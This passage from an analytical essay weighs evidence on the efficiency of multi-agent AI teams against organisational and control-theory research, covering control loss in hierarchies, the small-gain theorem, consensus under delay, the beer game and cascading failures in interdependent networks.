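Kim and colleagues also tested whether more varied teams do better, as the theory of shared mistakes predicts. They tried 13 mixtures of models on the web research tasks. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, and decentralised ones scored 2.0 points higher. Replacing a strong model with a weaker one makes the agents less alike but also more often wrong, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of using weaker models.

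The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. According to the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted, doubling a team's size roughly triples its turns, and a team of ten would need about 157. They conclude that under a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little left for their own reasoning. But the curve combines very different arrangements, and their own test of larger teams does not show such a strict limit. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier.

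### How many agents to build a website

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents much more widely, from 1 to 32. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The agents, which ran on a version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, built eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. As the number of agents increased, the number of tokens per agent fell at first and then rose, with the lowest point at about eight agents for most of the applications.

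Wu and colleagues call this point the empirical optimum, but it is not the most efficient team size. If one agent builds an application with 10,000 tokens and eight agents build the same application with 5,000 tokens each, the number of tokens per agent halves but the total rises to 40,000. In the experiment, total tokens kept rising with the number of agents, so a larger team was less efficient unless it built a correspondingly better application. Wu and colleagues did not compare quality across team sizes. The rise in tokens per agent in large teams fits Gunther's formula, in which communication takes a growing share of everyone's work.

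They then designed a team in which specialists communicate mostly through a coordinator, which limits the number of links. On five applications, the team completed 84 percent of the required functions, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, an older system with specialised roles. But it took almost six times as long and used four times as many tokens, so MetaGPT completed more than twice as many functions per token.

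The comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was much closer. The team completed 85.7 percent of the functions and Claude Code 82.0 percent, with nearly the same number of tokens. The team was slower, averaging 214.5 seconds to Claude Code's 159.7, although most of that difference came from one of the five applications. A coordinator may have limited the team's token use, but dividing the work did not make it faster. Even two agents can be too many for some programming tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one.

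### Finishing sooner or using less computation

Parallel work can save a lot of time without saving any computation. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) reports an example with a small puzzle-solving model. With one puzzle on one chip, 100 parallel attempts took 0.18 seconds, while a single long attempt with the same amount of computation took 8.0 seconds and was about 11 percentage points less accurate. The parallel attempts were faster because they used parts of the chip that the long attempt left idle. When the experimenters ran 1,024 puzzles together, the chip was already fully used, and parallel attempts lost this speed advantage. A company that serves many customers at once may therefore gain less from parallel agents than a single user who wants a fast answer and has spare hardware.

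Moonshot AI trained an orchestrator for Kimi K2.5 that creates specialised agents and runs them in parallel. *The swarm that designs itself*, a blog post by Doubleword, a company that built on this work, reports that the swarm responded 4.5 times as quickly as a single agent and raised the score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 60.6 to 78.4. These figures measure speed and quality, which could both improve while efficiency fell.

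Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent sends others to search at the same time, used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to a company report cited by Kim and colleagues. This figure overstates the cost of dividing the work, because one agent doing the same research would also use more tokens than a chat. Even so, only fairly valuable questions justify the expense.

A developer with a fixed number of tokens can spend them on one long attempt or several shorter ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares one attempt with ten that share the same total. Ten attempts did better once the total reached about 23,000 tokens on medical questions from HealthBench, about 219,000 on the very hard academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and 23 to 30 million on the programming tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. Below the programming threshold, each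 attempt ran out of tokens before making enough progress. The ten attempts counted as a success if any one of them was right, so a developer who can't recognise the right answer would gain less. Newer models generally gained less from parallel attempts than older ones.

Splitting work among agents can save computation if it keeps each agent's context short. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of five independent subtasks. A single agent doing them in order still has the first four in its context while it works on the fifth, whereas five agents would have only one each. As with the ledgers, a single agent could make the same saving by clearing its context after each subtask.

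The cost of long tasks also matters for single agents. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has found that the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a person would need, has grown exponentially for years. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the cost of completing these tasks may have grown even faster than their length. If the cost tripled each time the length doubled, replacing one hour of human work would cost 1.5 times as much after one doubling and 7.6 times as much after five. Parallel agents could shorten the wait, but they would lower this cost only if they also used less computation.

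*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, objects that a longer task naturally needs more computation, just as it needs more hours from a person. It argues for comparing the cost of the AI's work with the cost of a person doing the same task. The reply suggests that most of the progress in 2025 probably did not come from spending more by this measure, with some exceptions such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

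Cheaper computation would make large teams easier to afford. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a team that uses 15 times as much computation as a single agent would cost slightly less in two years than the single agent costs now. The single agent would also be 16 times cheaper by then, so the team's relative efficiency would not improve, but its speed might justify the lower cost.

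## How organisations divide work and what they lose

Companies had to limit communication long before anyone built teams of AI agents. Suppose each of a firm's 10,000 employees has one question a day for the chief executive, and each answer takes a minute. She can answer only 480 in an eight-hour day, so other people have to answer the rest, about 95 percent, usually without knowing everything she knows.

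### What a message is worth

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner worked out how much a group loses when its members act without knowing what the others know. Their theory of teams, an early draft of which appeared as *Economic Theory of Teams* (1958), defines a team as a group of people who want the same thing but control different decisions and have different information. The value of communication is how much more the team can expect to earn if its members act on shared rather than private information, using the best possible rules in both cases.

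Suppose two sales managers, Anna and Ben, each independently have an even chance of receiving a large order in any week. Their factory can fill only one large order, which earns £10,000. If both managers accept one, the firm pays the disappointed customer £6,000. Without communication, their best rule is to accept every order. In half of all weeks exactly one order arrives and the firm earns £10,000, and in a quarter of weeks two arrive and it earns £4,000, so the average is £6,000. If Anna tells Ben whether she has accepted an order, the firm earns £10,000 in three weeks out of four, or £7,500 on average. Her one-bit message is therefore worth £1,500 a week.

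If the compensation were £20,000, accepting every order would earn only £2,500 on average. The managers would do better to agree in advance that only Anna accepts orders, which would earn £5,000. Communication would then be worth £2,500. A standing rule can replace some messages, but not all. If the two orders always arrived in the same week, the rule that only Anna accepts would lose nothing and her message would be worthless, because a message has value only if the recipient could not predict its content and would act on it.

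In a large team, the other members may be easier to predict as a group. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, study a manager who divides a scarce resource among many processes, each with its own local manager. They compare a team in which only the resource manager has full information with one in which everybody does. The difference might be small. For example, if 10,000 branches each have an even chance of needing an extra machine, the total will usually be within about 1 percent of 5,000, so a branch manager gains little from learning the exact number. Groves and Radner (1972) also consider managers who exchange only prices and demands.

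This predictability disappears when the same event affects every branch. In a recession, perhaps only 1,000 branches need a machine, and no branch manager can work that out from her own sales. It is therefore much safer for local managers to ignore ordinary variations at other branches than to ignore a change that affects them all.

### Keeping decisions inside divisions

Early large companies mostly had one department for each function, such as purchasing, manufacturing and sales. If one model of car sold unexpectedly well, all three departments had to adjust, and only the chief executive had authority over them all. In *Microanalytic Business History*, the economist Oliver Williamson explains that growth overloaded these firms' top managers, while department heads sometimes pursued their own goals at the firm's expense.

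In the 1920s the chemical company Du Pont and the car maker General Motors (GM) adopted a different structure, which the historian Alfred Chandler described in *Strategy and Structure* (1962). They created divisions for particular products, brands or regions, each with its own operations. The head of a division could now settle most questions about its products. A general office monitored the divisions, allocated money among them and made long-term plans.

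If five divisions each make 200 decisions a year that involve several departments, a chief executive in the old structure has to deal with 1,000 decisions. In the new one, she might receive four reports and one budget request from each division, 25 documents in total. This is close to Simon's near-decomposability, since fast changes stay inside the divisions and only slow ones pass between them.

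Divisions interact with the general office rarely, but the effects can be large, because one budget decision can close a factory. Williamson thinks the general office is essential to the structure's success. He contrasts this structure with a holding company, which also has divisions but has little central staff to plan or to move cash to the divisions that use it best. In his view, weakening the divisions' links to the general office further would therefore make the firm less efficient.

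The multidivisional form became usual among large American companies. *The spread of the multidivisional form among large firms, 1919–1979* (2000) finds that leaders adopted it when, among other circumstances, their firms sold several products, related or not, as Chandler would have expected. But the form's popularity is weak evidence that it is efficient, because companies copy one another.

Freeland examined GM's internal memos for *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation* and found that the company only briefly kept a firm separation between long-term planning at the centre and daily decisions in the divisions. This fits poorly with the theory of Chandler and Williamson, who attribute the structure's success to that separation. GM's chief executive, Alfred Sloan, wanted division managers on the committees that set policy and allocated money, although his autobiography recommended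 keeping them off. GM prospered for decades while mixing the two roles. It restored the separation in 1958, after the most successful decade in its history, and its long decline began afterwards.

Freeland's explanation is that managers carry out a plan more willingly if they helped make it. Team theory leaves out this benefit of communication because it assumes everyone already wants the same thing. The timing does not prove his case, though. Volkswagen was taking customers from GM by the mid-1950s, and the 1973 oil embargo badly hurt GM as a maker of large cars. GM also stayed profitable into the 1970s. Its history does show that a divided company can succeed for a long time with much more communication between levels than the textbook recommends.

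### How instructions fade on the way down

Decisions made at the centre still have to reach the people who carry them out. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that what is lost along the way limits how large a firm can grow. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*). Part of his evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or drawing along a chain. In one case, 18 people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl turned into a recognisable cat.

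If each level of managers preserves a fraction α of what it receives, then after k levels the surviving fraction is

αᵏ

The number of levels depends on the span of control, the number of subordinates each manager has. The table compares two ways of managing 15,625 workers, assuming each level preserves 90 percent of the intent.

| | Span of 5 | Span of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of managers | 6 | 3 |
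| Number of managers | 3,906 | 651 |
| Intent that reaches the workers | 53% | 73% |
| Manager's time per subordinate in a 40-hour week | 8 hours | 1.6 hours |

A wide span of control can lose its advantage because a manager with 25 subordinates has less time to explain what she wants, answer questions and notice misunderstandings. If this reduces the share of the original intent preserved at each level from 90 to 81 percent, only 53 percent survives three levels, the same as after six levels with a span of five. How wide a span can be therefore depends on the work. Twenty-five people who do the same routine job may need less attention than five whose jobs affect one another.

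*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* weighs managers' pay against the cost of slow decisions and concludes that spans should widen towards the bottom. This is probably because most managers work there, so widening those spans saves the most pay. In the example with a span of five, 3,125 of the 3,906 managers are on the lowest level.

In Williamson's argument, a larger firm can produce more in total even as output per worker falls. With a span of five and α at 0.9, an added level multiplies the workforce by 5 and its useful output by 4.5. Output per worker falls by a tenth with each added level, until it no longer covers the worker's cost. Suppose a worker whose instructions arrived intact would produce twice what he costs, including his share of managers' pay. The firm can then have at most six levels, because only 48 percent of the intent would survive seven. If α rises to 0.95,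 it can have 13 levels and more than a billion workers. That workforce is unrealistic, but it shows how sensitive the limit is to small improvements in communication.

The calculation assumes that errors only accumulate, but a worker who receives a strange order may ask what it means, and a written order can pass through six levels unchanged. Even so, there is some evidence that size hurts firms. Canback (2003), in *Bureaucratic limits of firm size*, analysed 784 large American manufacturers and found that diseconomies of scale reduced growth and profitability, while economies of scale increased them. Data from a single period can't establish that bureaucracy caused the difference, and control loss is only one way size might hurt performance.

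In Williamson's model, control is lower in a taller hierarchy but does not decline over time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe how it could decline. If a manager's picture of the work is slightly wrong, she asks for the wrong facts, the answers make her picture worse, and her next questions are worse still. They simulated one manager and one honest, obedient subordinate in an unchanging environment. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, control held up for a while and then collapsed suddenly and permanently. The other two collapsed in longer runs.

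This collapse is instability in the strict sense, because a disturbance grows as it travels round a loop. But it depends on the assumption that the answers deteriorate faster than the questions. When the adequacy of the answers fell only in proportion to that of the questions, control varied without collapsing. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn thought a proportional decline unrealistic, so they made it steeper. Bartlett's experiments give some support for the direction of that change, but not for its size. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn acknowledge that the model proves nothing by itself, so their conclusion that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable is a conjecture.

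### Schools, reactors and aircraft carriers

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, described loose coupling more favourably in 1976, using schools as his main example. A head teacher and a classroom teacher respond to each other, but what one does usually has a limited effect on the other. Weick listed several advantages of this arrangement and found a drawback in nearly all of them. Trouble in one department does not spread, but the department may also get little help. Teachers can adapt lessons to their own pupils, but a good method may never reach other classrooms. Loose coupling also lets a school ignore both passing fashions and good advice.

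The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the opposite kind of system in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called a system complex if its parts can interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and tightly coupled if events follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a pump failure shut down the reactor, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure, then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping. Other instruments suggested that there was too much water, so the operators reduced the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

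Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen eventually in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity alone is less dangerous. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but people usually have weeks to sort them out. He also thought no form of management could suit a nuclear plant, because people on the spot need to be free to investigate unexpected interactions, while tight coupling requires central control and an immediate, uniform response.

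Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations manage both. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. On a carrier, orders normally follow rank, but when the pace increases, decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The crew can combine local judgement with common action because they train constantly and follow the same procedures. Many people on a carrier also check the same things, which makes it less efficient.

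A good safety record can't settle the dispute, because an organisation with a 1 percent chance of disaster each year has an 82 percent chance of avoiding one for 20 years. The Berkeley group also chose organisations that were already known for reliability, so their studies don't show how often similar practices fail. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined how the United States handled its nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear detonation, but he found a long series of close calls, some of which began with safety measures that had made the system more complex.

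Loose coupling gives people time to correct a mistake and keeps it from spreading, but it slows any action that everyone has to take together. Suppose a company discovers that a component is dangerous and wants ten divisions to stop using it. If each division independently has a 90 percent chance of complying within a day, the chance that all ten do is only 35 percent. Divisions may also fail to agree on a common standard, even if all of them would benefit from one. *Technology strategy, governance structure and interdivisional coordination* (1995) argues that central control is worthwhile when the gains from a common standard are large. It recommends that companies using such control also make division managers' rewards depend less on their own division's results, so that they have less reason to hold out for the standard they already use.

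### Slow networks and better solutions

A loosely coupled group may also find better solutions because it takes longer to agree. David Lazer and Allan Friedman tested this idea in 2007 by simulating 100 agents working on the same problem. A solution consisted of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depended on several of the others. In each round, an agent copied the best solution among its neighbours if that was better than its own. Otherwise it tried changing one choice and kept the change if it helped.

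When every agent could see every other, they all copied the best early solution and improved it until no single change helped, even if a very different solution would have been better. When the agents stood in a line and saw only their immediate neighbours, a good solution took up to 99 rounds to travel from one end to the other, which gave other agents time to develop alternatives. The line was behind at first but eventually found better solutions than the fully connected group. The advantage disappeared on simple problems, where every improvement leads towards the same best answer.

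Experiments with people have given mixed results:

- Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone (2008) had groups guess numbers to find the highest point of a hidden curve. Full communication worked best when the curve had one peak. With several peaks, a network of mostly local links did best.
- Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) had groups of 16 search a hidden map for oil. Networks that spread information quickly did better, even though the map had the many peaks that should have favoured slow ones.
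- Jesse Shore, Ethan Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave groups a mystery to solve. Members of tightly knit clusters gathered a wider range of facts but considered a narrower range of answers.
- Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2020) ran 16 data-science competitions, in which the groups with slower networks found better statistical models.

Mason and Watts gave every person the same number of links in all their networks, so they tested the arrangement of links rather than their number. Their result may differ from the simulation because real people don't always copy a better neighbour, which preserves some variety even when information spreads quickly. The experiments are evidence that slow communication helps on some hard problems, but not that sparse networks are better in general.

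Changing when people communicate may work better than removing links between them. In 2018 Bernstein, Shore and Lazer had groups of three look for the shortest route through a set of cities. Depending on the group, members saw one another's routes constantly, at intervals or never. Groups in constant contact found better routes on average than isolated groups, but found the best route less often. Groups with intermittent contact had good averages and also found the best route often. DiLoCo's workers also communicate only at intervals.

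### Would an AI executive need fewer levels?

Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every member of an organisation and so need fewer levels of management. If all 15,625 workers in the earlier example were AI agents, the executive could easily send an order directly to each of them, as a human executive could by email. If 90 percent of the order's intent survived that single step, control would be much better than with six levels, where 53 percent survives.

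Reading the replies is harder. If each agent sends a daily report of 1,000 tokens, the executive receives 15.6 million tokens a day. A model with a million-token context could fit only 64 tokens from each agent, about 50 words. In Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment, a small model made far more mistakes with even tens of thousands of tokens in its context. Williamson described the same trade-off in human firms, where a fully occupied executive can learn about new parts of the organisation only by hearing less about the old ones.

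Unlike a person, an AI executive can make copies of itself. If 625 copies each read 25 reports, together they can read every word. But each has read only its own 25, so they have to write summaries for 25 more copies, which write summaries for one. The result is the hierarchy of three levels and 651 managers from the table, with copies as the middle managers. The levels also save time, as the group coordinators did in the 100-hour job, because the copies can read at the same time.

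The copies might well be better middle managers than people, because they could forward exact text and would be more likely to share the executive's aims. Williamson, however, expected some control loss even when everyone's aims agree. If each level preserved 99 percent of the intent, 94 percent would survive six levels and 97 percent would survive three, so there would be little reason to remove any. AI may therefore lead to larger organisations whose levels pass on intent more accurately, rather than to flatter ones.

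Genewein and colleagues present the AI executive as a possibility and report no experiment on it. They also say that moving data between chips can become the main limit on performance. In the nearest evidence so far, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams needed far more turns than a single agent without succeeding more often. Better models may need fewer turns, but the orchestrators in those teams directed only a few agents, far fewer than 15,625.

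Having fewer levels could also leave an organisation with less usable information. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little. A middle manager who reduces 25 reports to one page has to decide what matters in them, and an executive who receives all the reports directly still has to do that work. Middle managers can also question an order before passing it on. If an executive with a direct line to all 15,625 agents misreads one report, every agent may act on the mistake before anyone checks it.

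## How connected parts can destabilise each other

A system can be unstable even if all its modules are stable, because a disturbance that dies away inside each module may grow as it passes between them. Suppose a couple share an electric blanket with a control for each side. With the right controls, each of them would soon be comfortable. But suppose they have swapped the controls by mistake. She feels a degree too cold and turns her control up, which warms his side. He then turns his control down, which makes her colder still.

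Whether the discomfort grows depends on how strongly they both react. If each of them changes the setting by 1.2 degrees for every degree of discomfort, her one degree of discomfort comes back as 1.44 degrees. If each changes it by 0.8 degrees, her discomfort comes back as 0.64 degrees and soon fades.

### The small-gain theorem

In control theory, the small-gain theorem generalises this arithmetic. It applies to parts that return to rest when left alone and that, under a limited push, are eventually displaced by no more than a fixed multiple of the largest push. That multiple is the part's gain. If two such parts form a loop and their gains multiply to less than 1, the loop is stable. One gain can be large if the other is small enough. For example, gains of 3 and 0.3 multiply to 0.9.

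A loop whose product is just below 1 is stable but still risky, because the returning effects add up. If the product is 0.9, a lasting push that would displace an isolated part by one unit can displace the same part in the loop by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten units in total.

Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, cover any number of parts, including parts whose gain changes with the size of the disturbance. When the gains are fixed, the condition concerns a table that lists every part's gain with respect to every other part. The table's spectral radius, the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks on each pass through the network, must be below 1. If N parts all affect one another with the same gain g, each part receives N − 1 pushes, and the condition becomes

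(N − 1)g < 1

The guarantee therefore requires g to be below 0.1 for 11 parts and below 0.01 for 101. Grouping the parts raises this limit. If 100 parts are split into ten groups of ten, with a single link between each pair of groups and no more than one outside link per part, then no part has more than ten neighbours and g can be almost 0.1. With 100 fully connected parts, g would need to be below about 0.01.

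The theorem also helps engineers who build modules separately. Each team has to keep its own module stable and its gain below an agreed figure, but it doesn't need to know how the other modules work.

The small-gain condition guarantees stability, but a system that fails it may still be stable, because the theorem uses only the size of each effect and allows for the worst case, in which all the effects reinforce one another. For example, if 100 fully connected parts have gains of 0.05, the left side of the condition is 4.95, far above the limit of 1. But if half of the effects are positive and half negative, at random, May's criterion gives 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, well below its limit of 1.

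Parts whose gain varies with the size of a disturbance need a safety margin at every size. Dashkovskiy and colleagues give an example of two parts that each pass on less than they receive. A disturbance of size 1 shrinks by 37 percent at each part, but one of size 10 shrinks by only 0.005 percent. A constant push of less than 0.0005 on each part is therefore enough to sustain a disturbance of size 10 in both, and even weaker pushes can sustain larger ones. Tests with small disturbances would not reveal this problem.

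### When information arrives late

A system that meets the small-gain condition stays stable however long its signals take, because delay doesn't make a push any larger. Stability that relies on opposing effects is more fragile. Suppose two units have equal and opposite effects of strength 3 on each other, as in the design by Kozachkov and colleagues, and each alone would recover at a rate of 1. The pair is stable without delay, but if signals take more than about 0.12 units of time in each direction, the swings grow. By the time a restraining push arrives, the unit may already be moving back, and the push sends it too far.

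Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray calculated how much delay a group can tolerate when its members are trying to agree, in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004). Each part has a number, such as a speed or an estimate, and moves it towards its neighbours' numbers at a rate proportional to the differences. Without delay, any connected network with two-way links settles on the average of the starting values. If every part acts on differences that are τ units of time old, the network settles only if

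τ < π / (2λ)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a table with each part's total link strength on the diagonal and the negative of each individual link strength everywhere else. If N parts all have links of strength 1 to one another, λ equals N, so the longest tolerable delay is π/(2N), or 0.157 for ten parts and 0.0157 for 100. If a part with one neighbour would take an hour to close the gap between them at its starting speed, the longest tolerable delay is about nine minutes for ten parts and less than a minute for 100.

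Larger groups tolerate less delay because their members move faster. A part that is one unit from the average of 100 parts starts moving back at a speed of 100, since it responds to all the others. With a delay of 0.0157 units of time, it would travel 1.57 units, well past the average, before the information it receives reflected any of that movement.

We can use the formula to compare different ways of connecting 100 parts. The last column of the table gives the rate at which the most persistent disagreement fades when there is no delay.

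| Arrangement | Links | Tolerable delay | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All linked, strength 1 | 4,950 | 0.0157 | 100 |
| One hub linked to the other 99, strength 1 | 99 | 0.0157 | 1 |
| Ten groups of ten, one link between each pair of groups, strength 1 | 495 | 0.131 | 0.9 |
| All linked, strength 1/100 | 4,950 | 1.57 | 1 |

The ten groups tolerate about eight times as much delay as the fully connected network, but take about 110 times as long to agree. The hub tolerates no more delay than the full network, although it has only a fiftieth as many links. For this reason, Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007) warn in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* against giving any part very many links. A coordinator who reacts strongly to 99 subordinates could cause the same problem.

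Dividing every link's strength by N works better than grouping. The network then tolerates a delay of up to 1.57 whatever its size, though when N is 100 each link has a hundredth of its former influence. The weakened network agrees slightly faster than the ten groups and tolerates twelve times as much delay. This is a reason not to split the network when every part has to reach the same value, unless the extra links cost too much or carry signals more slowly. Hou (2017) also describes a "fundamental tradeoff" between how well a group agrees and how much delay it can tolerate, in a model where the parts have momentum.

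Giving one part of a system more information can destabilise the whole. Olfati-Saber and colleagues analyse a formation of vehicles that respond to their neighbours' positions after a delay. A single vehicle's controller has a reasonable safety margin, and the whole formation is stable with a smaller margin. The formation becomes unstable when one link is added, so that vehicle 1 also responds to its position relative to vehicle 6.

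These limits assume that each part learns its own value as late as it learns its neighbours' values. *First and Second Order Consensus with Constant Uniform Delays* (2023) distinguishes this case from one where only the neighbours' values arrive late. If every part in the 2004 model knew its own value immediately, the group would eventually agree despite any fixed delay, though not necessarily on the average. Slow messages are therefore less dangerous in this model than slow reactions, which cause a part to keep correcting an error it has already corrected.

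### The beer game

People make this mistake in the beer game, a business-school exercise about a supply chain. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player up the chain, but an order takes about four weeks to arrive. Unsold beer costs money to store, and unfilled orders cost twice as much.

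In 1989, John Sterman published results from 11 teams that had played the beer distribution game, a simulation of a supply chain. Customers ordered four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Weekly orders peaked at an average of 15 cases for the retailers, 19 for the wholesalers, 27 for the distributors and 32 for the factories, so an increase of four cases had grown to 28 by the top of the chain. Orders then collapsed as the surplus beer arrived. The teams' costs averaged about ten times what Sterman calculated they could have achieved with a simple ordering rule.

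Suppose a retailer is eight cases short and orders eight extra. A week later nothing has arrived, so she orders eight more. After four weeks she has ordered 32 extra cases to cover a shortage of eight. Sterman estimated that players took account of only about a third of the beer they had already ordered. They could have avoided much of the trouble, without communicating with anyone else, by subtracting undelivered orders from each new one.

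More communication also reduces the swings. In 2006 Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue reported that the swings persisted when players knew the pattern of customer demand but shrank when they could see one another's stocks. When each player sees only the next player's orders, the chain is loosely coupled in the sense of low bandwidth, which made the swings worse here. The game lasts only 36 weeks, so it is better evidence that a disturbance grows from one part to the next than that it would keep growing over time.

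### Networks that depend on each other

Some disturbances spread as cascades, in which one part's failure causes others to fail. The damage can be far larger than the original fault. The risk depends partly on whether the parts need each other to work or only exchange something.

Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues studied the second situation in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009; published in *Nature* in 2010). For example, a network of computers might control a network of power stations. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the station's electricity. A part works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

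When some stations fail, their computers fail too. This cuts other computers off from the main computer network, so the stations that rely on those computers also fail. That may isolate more stations, and the damage passes back and forth until no further parts fail or almost nothing is left.

The table shows the results of their theory for large random networks in which each part has an average of five links within its own network. It compares a single network with a pair of networks that depend on each other, after random failures in one network.

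| Parts that fail at first | Still working, single network | Still working, each of two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 65% |
| 50% | 45% | 31% |
| 52% | 42% | Almost none |
| 70% | 17% | Almost none |
| 80% | Almost none | Almost none |

The single network shrinks gradually, but the dependent networks go from about a quarter of their parts working to almost none when the initial failures pass 51 percent. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, likewise describes isolated networks breaking up gradually and interdependent ones collapsing abruptly. The pair's weakness is hard to see before the collapse, since it does almost as well as the single network after 30 percent of the parts fail.

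Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs, the few highly connected parts of a network, make networks that depend on each other more vulnerable to random failures. A hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected part in the other, so a minor failure can remove it. In a single network, hubs usually improve survival, because most random failures hit parts with few links.

Looser dependence makes the collapse less abrupt. Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin showed in 2010 that if few enough parts depend on the other network, both networks break up gradually, as a single one does. This supports the proposal to couple modules loosely, provided that coupling is measured by how many parts cannot work without the other module. Exchanging a thousand optional messages may therefore be safer than relying on one input that a module needs to run.

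### How much connection is best

Links can also relieve an overloaded part. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied this effect with power grids in mind in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*. A grid can absorb load that would otherwise cause failures in its neighbour. But failures can also spread between grids, as in August 2003, when the largest blackout in North American history spread from a grid in Ohio to one in Michigan and then to Ontario and New York.

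The model represents load as grains of sand that fall on randomly chosen parts. When a part has as many grains as links, it topples and sends one grain along each link. This may make its neighbours topple too, starting a cascade. A small share of the moving grains disappears, so the sand doesn't accumulate forever. Most cascades are small, but a few reach almost every part.

One study simulated two networks of 2,000 parts, each part with three links inside its own network. It varied the probability that a part also had a link to the other network, and recorded how often a cascade toppled more than half of one network. Raising this probability from 0.001 to about 0.075 made such cascades 70 percent rarer, but raising it further made them more common again.

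With few links between the networks, load that crosses from one to the other usually causes only a small cascade there. With many links, load returns more easily, and the other network's large cascades spread to the first. The best arrangement had about 150 links between the networks, compared with 3,000 inside each. This is much closer to "communicating sparingly" than the best attractor networks of Pradhan and colleagues, in which half of each unit's links went to other modules.

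The best number of links depends on whose failures matter and how large they are:

- Small cascades in one network are rarest when it has no outside links at all.
- The largest cascades across both networks together grow as links are added, mainly because every new link lets the system hold more load. When Brummitt and colleagues replaced internal links with external ones instead of adding more, these cascades did not grow significantly.
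- Two unequal networks want different numbers of links. When one had three internal links per part and the other had four, the best probability was about 0.05 for the first and 0.3 for the second.

A module that adds links to protect itself may therefore make the whole system's worst failures larger. Brummitt and colleagues found similar patterns when they used the layouts of two real grids in the south-eastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them. Doubling the links to 16 reduced the size of the largest cascades in one of the grids. But the model represents load as grains of sand, which do not follow the laws of electricity, so a grid operator cannot use it to decide how many lines to build.

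### Overloads and the size of a network

Overloads can also limit how large a connected network can become. *Structural instability of large-scale functional networks* (Mizutaka and Yakubo, 2018) models a network in which each part's load fluctuates at random and a part fails if its load exceeds its capacity. In the paper's main example, a part with five links has an average load of 5 and a capacity of about 14, and only about one part in a thousand exceeds its capacity in any round.

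When a part fails, the remaining parts share its load, so some of them may fail in the next round. The cascade stops only when a round passes without a failure. A network of 100 parts usually gets through a round without a failure, while a network of 10,000 has about ten failures in the first round. Larger networks therefore have longer cascades, even though each part has the same safety margin.

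The outcome depends on how quickly the total load falls as the network shrinks. After each round, the model multiplies the original load by the share of links that remain, raised to a power r. If half the links remain and r is 1, the load also halves, and each remaining link carries as much as before. If r is 0.5, the load falls only to 71 percent of the original, and each remaining link carries 41 percent more.

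Mizutaka and Yakubo found a maximum stable size for values of r up to 0.8. Beyond a certain point, making the initial network larger left a smaller connected network after the cascade, and soon almost nothing. With a high enough r, the network could grow without limit. Cutting the load quickly can therefore remove the size limit without dividing the network, just as limiting attention scores stabilised Kimi K2 without dividing the model. Mizutaka and Yakubo give the example of a financial bailout that reduces debts during a chain of bankruptcies.

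Near the network's maximum size, the largest connected group left after a cascade contained only 10 to 15 percent of the original network. An operator who waited for this warning sign would already have lost most of the system, so it is more useful to watch whether the share that survives a cascade falls faster than usual as the network grows.

In this model, networks with a few highly connected parts, or hubs, had a higher maximum size. But hubs also make agreement more sensitive to delay and dependent networks more fragile, so a designer needs to know which kind of failure is most likely before deciding whether to use one.

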